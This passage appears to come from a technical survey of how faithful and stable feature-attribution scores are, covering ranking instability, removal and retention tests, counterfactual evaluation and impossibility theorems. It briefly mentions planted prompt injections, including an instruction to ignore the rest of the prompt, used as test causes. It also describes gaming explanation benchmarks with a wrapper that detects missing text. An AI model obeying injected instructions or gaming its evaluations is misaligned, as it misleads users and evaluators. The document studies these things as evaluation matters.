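No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two of the models give a pair of features opposite orders. Suppose feature j scores higher in one model and feature k scores higher in another. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say j. A stable ranking has to keep j first for the second model too, but k scores higher there, so the ranking is not faithful to that model. The same argument applies if the ranking puts k first. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof of this theorem in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

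Correlation makes opposite orders likely, although the proof doesn't involve it. When two features carry the same information, a model can predict equally well from either, and chance events in training may determine which one it relies on. In gradient-boosted trees, the feature that the first tree uses has an advantage. With a correlation of 0.9, the idealised theory predicts that this feature will appear in 5.3 times as many splits as the other. In simulations, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

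Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains many models, averages each feature's scores across them, and reports a tie when the models don't clearly favour one order. Averages are almost never exactly equal, so they divide the gap between two features' averages by its standard error and treat a result below 1.96 as a tie. With only a few models, this test can report ties between features that differ.

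The formula for n above also gives the number of models to train, with σ now measuring how much the gap varies between models. For one pair of features in a breast cancer dataset, the gap was about 0.15 times σ, so the formula gives 120 models. Averaging scores over 25 models still put the pair in the wrong order 29.8% of the time. Caraker and colleagues report no errors with 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so this may be because every average used the same 50 models. The formula predicts an error rate of about 14% for 50 models.

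### How often rankings change

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted models on each of 77 public tabular datasets, changing only the random seed. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models ranked the two in the opposite order from the majority. By this definition, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more, partly because datasets with more features have more pairs and one unstable pair is enough.

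They call 68% conservative because a sample of 20 models can miss an unstable pair. But the test can also label a stable pair unstable. If one order occurs in only 8% of models, it will still appear in at least three out of 20 about a fifth of the time.

Correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unstable. In the breast cancer data, two measurements of cell size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped ranks in 48% of comparisons. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, swapped in only 2% because one feature was clearly more important. In a dataset of consumer loans, none of the correlated pairs were unstable.

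Another experiment on the breast cancer data separated changes in the model from noise in the method. When Caraker and colleagues kept one neural network fixed and repeated Kernel SHAP with different random background rows, 11% of the feature pairs were unstable with 50 rows and 4% with 200. Across 20 separately trained networks, 87% of the pairs were unstable. Training differences therefore mattered far more than sampling noise, although the networks also had different training and test data, which may have contributed to the 87%.

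There is much less evidence on language models. Caraker and colleagues scored the words in ten sentences by how much attention they received in DistilBERT, a smaller variant of BERT, and checked whether neighbouring words kept the same order across versions of the model. After fine-tuning with five random seeds, 14.5% of the neighbouring pairs were unstable, meaning that their order changed in more than 10% of comparisons. With only five models, a single disagreement exceeds that cutoff. When the researchers instead added random noise to the attention weights of ten copies, 88% of the pairs were unstable.

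The fine-tuning result is more relevant because people don't deploy models with random noise added to their weights. Across the fine-tuned models, the rankings of whole sentences had an average correlation of 0.956, so the order stayed mostly the same. Attention scores also require access to the model's internals and may behave differently from deletion scores. Caraker and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and don't claim that their theorem covers attention in language models.

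### One fixed model or many versions

The theorem doesn't prevent an auditor from ranking the inputs of one fixed model, because its stability requirement applies across several models. Without that requirement, the model's own scores provide a faithful ranking. Random answers and random choices of altered prompts still add noise to the scores, but more runs on the same model can reduce it. Averaging over other models would mix in the behaviour of systems no one is using.

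Caraker and colleagues argue that auditing a single model for indirect discrimination amounts to a coin flip when the relevant features are correlated and similarly important. This applies only to what might happen if the lender retrained its model. The auditor may still be able to measure how much the deployed model depends on an applicant's address.

In a lending simulation by Caraker and colleagues, 43.2% of 6,602 rejected applicants would have received a different main reason depending on which of 25 similar models the lender used. They recommend basing the reasons on the models' average scores. But only one model made the decision, and it may have relied heavily on a feature that is tied with another in the average. An explanation of the decision should therefore start from that model's own scores.

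Predicting how the next version will behave requires evidence from several models. Horovicz and Goldshmidt leave the stability of TokenSHAP's scores across models to future research. The formula for the number of models is unreliable here because it assumes independent training runs of the same kind. Commercial releases are few and differ in size, data and training method, so an average over three of them may be a poor predictor of the fourth.

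An analyst comparing releases can at least use the same altered prompts for each one, so that a change in the scores doesn't come from a different set of deletions. Scoring A and B as a group also helps, because every release may give the date only when at least one of them is present, even if their individual ranks reverse with each release.

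## Tests of attribution scores and their blind spots

An attribution score can be the same on every run and still be wrong. Scores are hard to check directly because nobody knows for certain which passages led to a real answer. Researchers usually test the scores' predictions instead, on the reasoning that removing a passage that matters should change the output.

### Removing, keeping and predicting

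Let T be the k units with the highest scores. The removal test deletes them and measures the loss:

top-k drop = v(N) − v(N∖T)

A larger drop is better. The retention test keeps only those units:

retention loss = v(N) − v(T)

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of language tasks in which people marked the text supporting each answer, brought the removal and retention tests into common use under the names comprehensiveness and sufficiency. As *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) explains, both measure how much confidence the model loses, so a good explanation has, confusingly, a low sufficiency value.

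The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, uses every unit's score instead of just the top few. The analyst deletes random sets of units, leaving S₁ to S_m, and adds up the scores of the units that remain each time. Then

LDS = ρ( v(S₁), …, v(S_m) ; sum of scores in S₁, …, sum of scores in S_m )

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both lists are in the same order. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took this measure from work on attributing a model's behaviour to its training examples.

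### What two copies do to each test

In the idealised bridge example, v is 1 when passage A or B is present and 0 otherwise. The table shows how three possible rankings perform.

| Ranking | Drop, top one removed | Drop, top two removed | Loss, only top one kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Removing one passage gives the same result for all three rankings, so the sensible one looks no better than the one that puts C first. It could even look worse. If C's wording slightly affects how the model phrases its answer, removing C might lower the log-probability by 0.02 and removing A by only 0.01. To see that the first ranking is right, the analyst has to remove two passages when there are two copies and five when there are five.

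Combining the two tests into one score can hide redundancy between passages. Trinh and colleagues multiply their versions of sufficiency and necessity and take the square root. Passage A alone restores the whole benefit of the context, so its sufficiency is 1, but removing it loses nothing, so its necessity is 0. The combined score is therefore 0, even though passage A is a correct choice. The separate scores are more useful because, as Trinh and colleagues point out, high sufficiency with low necessity is a sign that other passages supply the same information.

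The LDS has a different weakness in that it falls as the number of copies grows. If A and B each get a score of 0.5, their Shapley value, the LDS over all subsets is 0.82. With five equally scored copies and no other passages, it falls to 0.31, because nearly every subset still contains the date, so v hardly ever changes.

But suppose the probability rises from 0.01 with no copies to 0.95 with one and 0.99 with two. The LDS for two copies is then 1, because it depends only on the order. The scores wrongly predict that the second copy adds as much as the first, and the test can't detect this error.

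### Grading a method by its own kind of edit

Cohen-Wang and colleagues call leave-one-out an "oracle" for the removal test with k = 1. Leave-one-out scores each passage by the effect of deleting it, and the test deletes the passage with the highest score, so no other method can do better. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) similarly argues that Value Zeroing, which zeroes parts of the model's internal representation of the input, should in theory be the upper bound on tests that measure changes in probability as text is removed or restored. With repeated passages, though, such an advantage is guaranteed only for the first removal, because scores from single removals can't show that two passages have to be removed together.

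The LDS favours methods that learn from random deletions. ContextCite fits its surrogate to them, and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* uses them to learn how much weight to give each of the model's attention heads. A high LDS is good evidence that such a method predicts the effects of random deletions, but weaker evidence about what the model relied on when it had the full input. Trinh and colleagues object that neither the LDS nor the top-k drop can expose a low score for a passage that repeats what the model already knows, because both tests also work by removing text.

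A developer can game these tests. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) wraps a classifier in a program that detects whether text is missing and adjusts the classifier's confidence accordingly. On one dataset of medical evidence, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention scores from 0.13 to 0.61 without changing the classifier's accuracy on complete texts. The comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words rose from 0.05 to 0.65, far above the 0.16 that LIME scored on the ordinary classifier. Any model that reacts strongly to missing words could produce a milder version of this result without anyone intending it.

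*Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes earlier work in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the filler used to replace inputs in the test.

### Testing with fluent counterfactuals

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tried to avoid broken text altogether. They had Gemma-2b, a small model from Google, classify film reviews and news articles. Their test works as follows:

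1. An attribution method ranks the words in a text by importance.
2. The program masks the top 10%.
3. A second language model, the editor, fills the gaps with text meant to change the classification to the runner-up label.
4. If the label doesn't change, the program masks another 10%, up to a limit of 50%.

The method that needs the fewest changes counts as the most faithful. To check whether the edited texts were normal, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how probable 200 original texts were under Gemma. They counted an edited text as off-distribution if it was less probable than 99% of the originals. The table shows the share of off-distribution texts among short film reviews when Kernel SHAP determined which words were changed.

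| What happened to the chosen words | Gemma fine-tuned on the task | General instruction-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| an editor rewrote them | 0.7–0.9% | 1.7–6.4% |
| deletion | 0.6% | 81.4% |
| mask token | 0.0% | 98.5% |
| attention blocked | 0% | 74.1% |

Fine-tuning on a narrow task tends to make a model worse at recognising unusual text. The measure may therefore no longer work on the fine-tuned model, so the low figures for that model don't show that masked text is normal.

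On the instruction-tuned model, the damage from deletion also depended on which method chose the words. It was 81.4% for Kernel SHAP and 19.9% for a gradient-based method. An ordinary deletion test would therefore compare the two methods on texts damaged to very different degrees.

For the fine-tuned model, all the ways of changing words gave similar rankings of the attribution methods. For the instruction-tuned model, the three editor models still gave similar rankings, but the rankings from deletion, masking and blocked attention correlated poorly with those from the editors and with one another. The agreement between editors is encouraging, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained all three in the same way, so they may make similar kinds of edits.

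The results also depended on the model being explained. For the fine-tuned model on short reviews, the gradient method needed to mask about 33% of the text, compared with 45% for a random ranking. Kernel SHAP needed 44%, barely better than random. For the instruction-tuned model on news articles, no method consistently beat the random ranking.

A flipped label doesn't prove that the model relied on the masked words. An editor filling one gap might write "never" and reverse a sentence's meaning without changing the evidence. Repeated evidence is less of a problem here than in the removal test with k = 1, because the program keeps masking until the label changes. But the test penalises a method that ranks one copy of the evidence first and the other last, even if the user needs only one copy.

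### Comparing with random choices

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, return to the question of how much the test depends on the edit, using seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They keep the top 20% of tokens, delete or replace the rest, and calculate

retention = (score with only those tokens − score with no text) / (score with all the text − score with no text)

They repeat this with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats.

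In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positivity score of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for empty text. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so the retention, or the share of the rise over empty text that remains, is 0.22/0.28 = 0.79. Filling the gaps with random words from other reviews lowers the score to 0.61 and the retention to 0.39. The win rate falls from 92% to 68%, although the explanation is the same.

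The changes in the experiments were much larger. For attention scores from Llama 3.2 on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, both rates were about 77%. Switching between deletion and replacement moved 5 of 28 results across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence.

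They recommend reporting both edits and treating disagreement as uncertainty. That is sensible, but agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because both edits could be wrong in the same way. Their replacement method turns the example into "gorgeous a seductive an", which is about as unnatural as the text that deletion leaves.

Comparing explanations with a random baseline is clearly better than relying on raw scores. With deletion, 18 of 56 explanations did worse than random tokens. In a separate test on reasoning steps, removing the steps ranked highest by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's explanation gave a high comprehensiveness of 0.86 on film reviews, but the win rate was only 20%, meaning that removing random steps usually had at least as large an effect.

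Redundancy can distort the results of this test as well. Suppose five of ten passages give the date, and a method correctly picks two of them. Of the 45 pairs that could be drawn at random, 35 include at least one of those five and preserve the answer equally well. Ties don't count as wins, so the correct choice has a win rate of 22%, which would be "anti-faithful" on the paper's scale.

### Adding a copy on purpose

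A more direct way to test how attribution scores handle dependence is to add dependence to the input. Sengupta and colleagues did this when they evaluated RISE, by duplicating, paraphrasing or reordering parts of a prompt without changing the output. Besides Dup-Split and rank stability, they measured how many of the five highest-scoring units stayed the same. The average overlap was 0.88 for attention, 0.83 for perturbation and 0.75 for RISE.

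Sengupta and colleagues treat any change in the scores as a fault in the explanation because, they say, the model's behaviour hasn't changed. But v can change when passages are removed, even if the output on the full prompt stays the same. Removing passage A loses the date only until the analyst adds passage B, so A's leave-one-out score correctly falls from 1 to 0. Reordering can also have a real effect, for example when a model repeats the wording of whichever duplicate comes first.

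If attribution scores are meant to divide credit, three requirements seem reasonable when someone adds an exact copy of a passage. Copies that affect the output equally should get equal scores, the total credit for the fact should stay the same, and passages about other things should keep their scores. Leave-one-out fails because the total for the date drops to 0, and testing each passage alone fails because the total doubles. Shapley values meet all three requirements in the simplest case but not in the question about the architect's birthplace, where a duplicate raised another passage's score. Owen values meet all three there if the analyst groups the copies.

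If the goal is to find which single edit would change the answer, A's score should fall when its duplicate, B, is added. Other goals call for different behaviour, so anyone running a duplication test has to specify which behaviour counts as correct before judging a method unreliable.

### A reliability index that includes redundancy

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose four requirements for explanations. Scores should stay stable under small changes to the input, when features become redundant, when the model's training continues, and when the data shift slightly. Their index turns the average change in the scores, called drift, into a number between 0 and 1:

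reliability = 1 / (1 + drift)

The redundancy test makes one feature nearly a copy of another and calculates the scores. It then drops the copy's score and compares the remaining scores with those calculated after merging the two features. The closest equivalent for passages is to add a copy of A and compare A's score before and after deleting the copy. If drift is the absolute difference between those two scores, the idealised bridge example gives these results.

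| Scoring rule | A's score with a copy present | A's score without it | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Shapley | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Tested alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same number for every passage | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This measure penalizes methods that divide credit between copies, but not those that give each copy full credit for the same fact. RISE, which gives both exact duplicates a score of zero, would also do badly, although the same lead author proposed both in the same month.

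The index's published results are hard to interpret. They come from brain recordings, motion sensors, electricity demand and images, not from text. The appendix gives permutation importance, which shuffles a feature and measures the effect, as an example of a method whose reliability approaches 1 as features become redundant, and SHAP as an example of a method that fails. But on the three non-image datasets, permutation importance had a redundancy drift of 0.97 to 1.00, which is a reliability of about 0.5. SHAP's reliability was slightly higher, at 0.51 to 0.57.

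MCIR, an earlier proposal from the same group, was the only method with zero drift throughout, a result the paper says holds "by construction". But the appendix shows that MCIR gives a near-duplicate a score close to zero. That score should rise when the copy disappears, so the drift should not be zero.

A method can also be stable without explaining anything. One that always returned the same scores had a perfect reliability over time of 1, but the features it selected had almost no predictive value (R² of about 0). A gradient method had a reliability of only 0.21 but an R² of 0.87. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient. Trinh and colleagues combine the stability of a ranking with its accuracy, because a method could rank passages wrongly in the same way every time.

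### Planting a known cause

An analyst can check attribution scores against a known cause by planting that cause in the prompt. The prompt injections that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used are one example, because a successful attack shows that the injected instruction changed the output. The value-substitution test for memory plants a false fact in a similar way. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) instead plants the cause in the model by editing what it knows, then checks whether tests of written explanations can tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. It found shortcomings in existing tests and recommends paraphrases and other edits that keep the text normal. Its results depend on how well the model editing worked.

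Planted causes are often unusually strong. An instruction to ignore the rest of the prompt is probably much easier to find than one sentence among several that each contribute a little. Tests with planted causes also cover redundancy only if the analyst plants redundant causes. A simple way to do this is to insert an invented fact once, then twice, then five times, and confirm each time that removing all the copies changes the answer. The analyst would then know that any one copy is enough, and could check whether a method finds all of them.

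### When scores can do no better than guessing

Better tests can't fix a score that lacks the information the user wants. The result of Caraker and colleagues limits rankings that must hold for several models. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit for a single model, even when the scores are exact. It applies to methods with two properties:

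- A method is complete if the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over some baseline, such as the training data.
- A method is linear if, whenever a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

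The theorem concerns questions about small changes to the current input, such as whether raising an applicant's credit score would help. Suppose a lender's model uses only the credit score, and the applicant's is 700. The model approves 60% of applicants with that score, compared with an average of 50%. Completeness therefore requires the credit score's attribution score to be 10 percentage points.

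Now imagine two such models. Near a credit score of 700, one approves more applicants as the score rises and the other approves fewer. We can keep both averages at 50% by adjusting each model's outputs for applicants far from 700. Both models then give the same attribution score, so an applicant can't use it to determine whether a higher or lower credit score would help. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

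Formally, a user looks at the score and decides between two possible behaviours. Sensitivity and specificity are the chances of deciding correctly under each behaviour, for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

and a coin flip already achieves 1. The same holds for asking whether the model reacts to a feature at all, so a score of zero doesn't show that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a published analysis of cancer trials that read near-zero Shapley values in exactly that way.

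This is a worst-case result, and it applies only to models flexible enough to behave differently far from the input. For a linear model, the scores can be used to answer these questions. But the problem also occurs in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing on almost every task. Plain gradients and LIME, which use only the model's behavior near the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method performed close to guessing.

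The proof assumes features that can take many values, so it doesn't directly cover passages that are either present or absent. But Shapley values fail in a similar way for two passages. The values are the same whether the passages are duplicates or complements, so they can't show whether removing one of them would change the answer.

The theorem limits what a user can infer from the attribution score alone, but the user can also run the model on the same input without A and see whether the output changes. Leave-one-out scores are measured this way, so the limit does not apply to them as long as the user asks only about single removals. The bridge example needs three altered prompts: one without A, one without B and one without both. If the answers vary at random, each prompt needs several runs.

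Broader questions take more trials to answer. Bilodeau and colleagues consider whether any 5% change to a feature moves the output by more than 1%, for a model whose output can't change faster than its input. Five random trials are enough, by their formula, to detect such an effect in one feature at least 92% of the time, with no false alarms. Detecting it 90% of the time takes about 20,000 trials when ten features are varied together.
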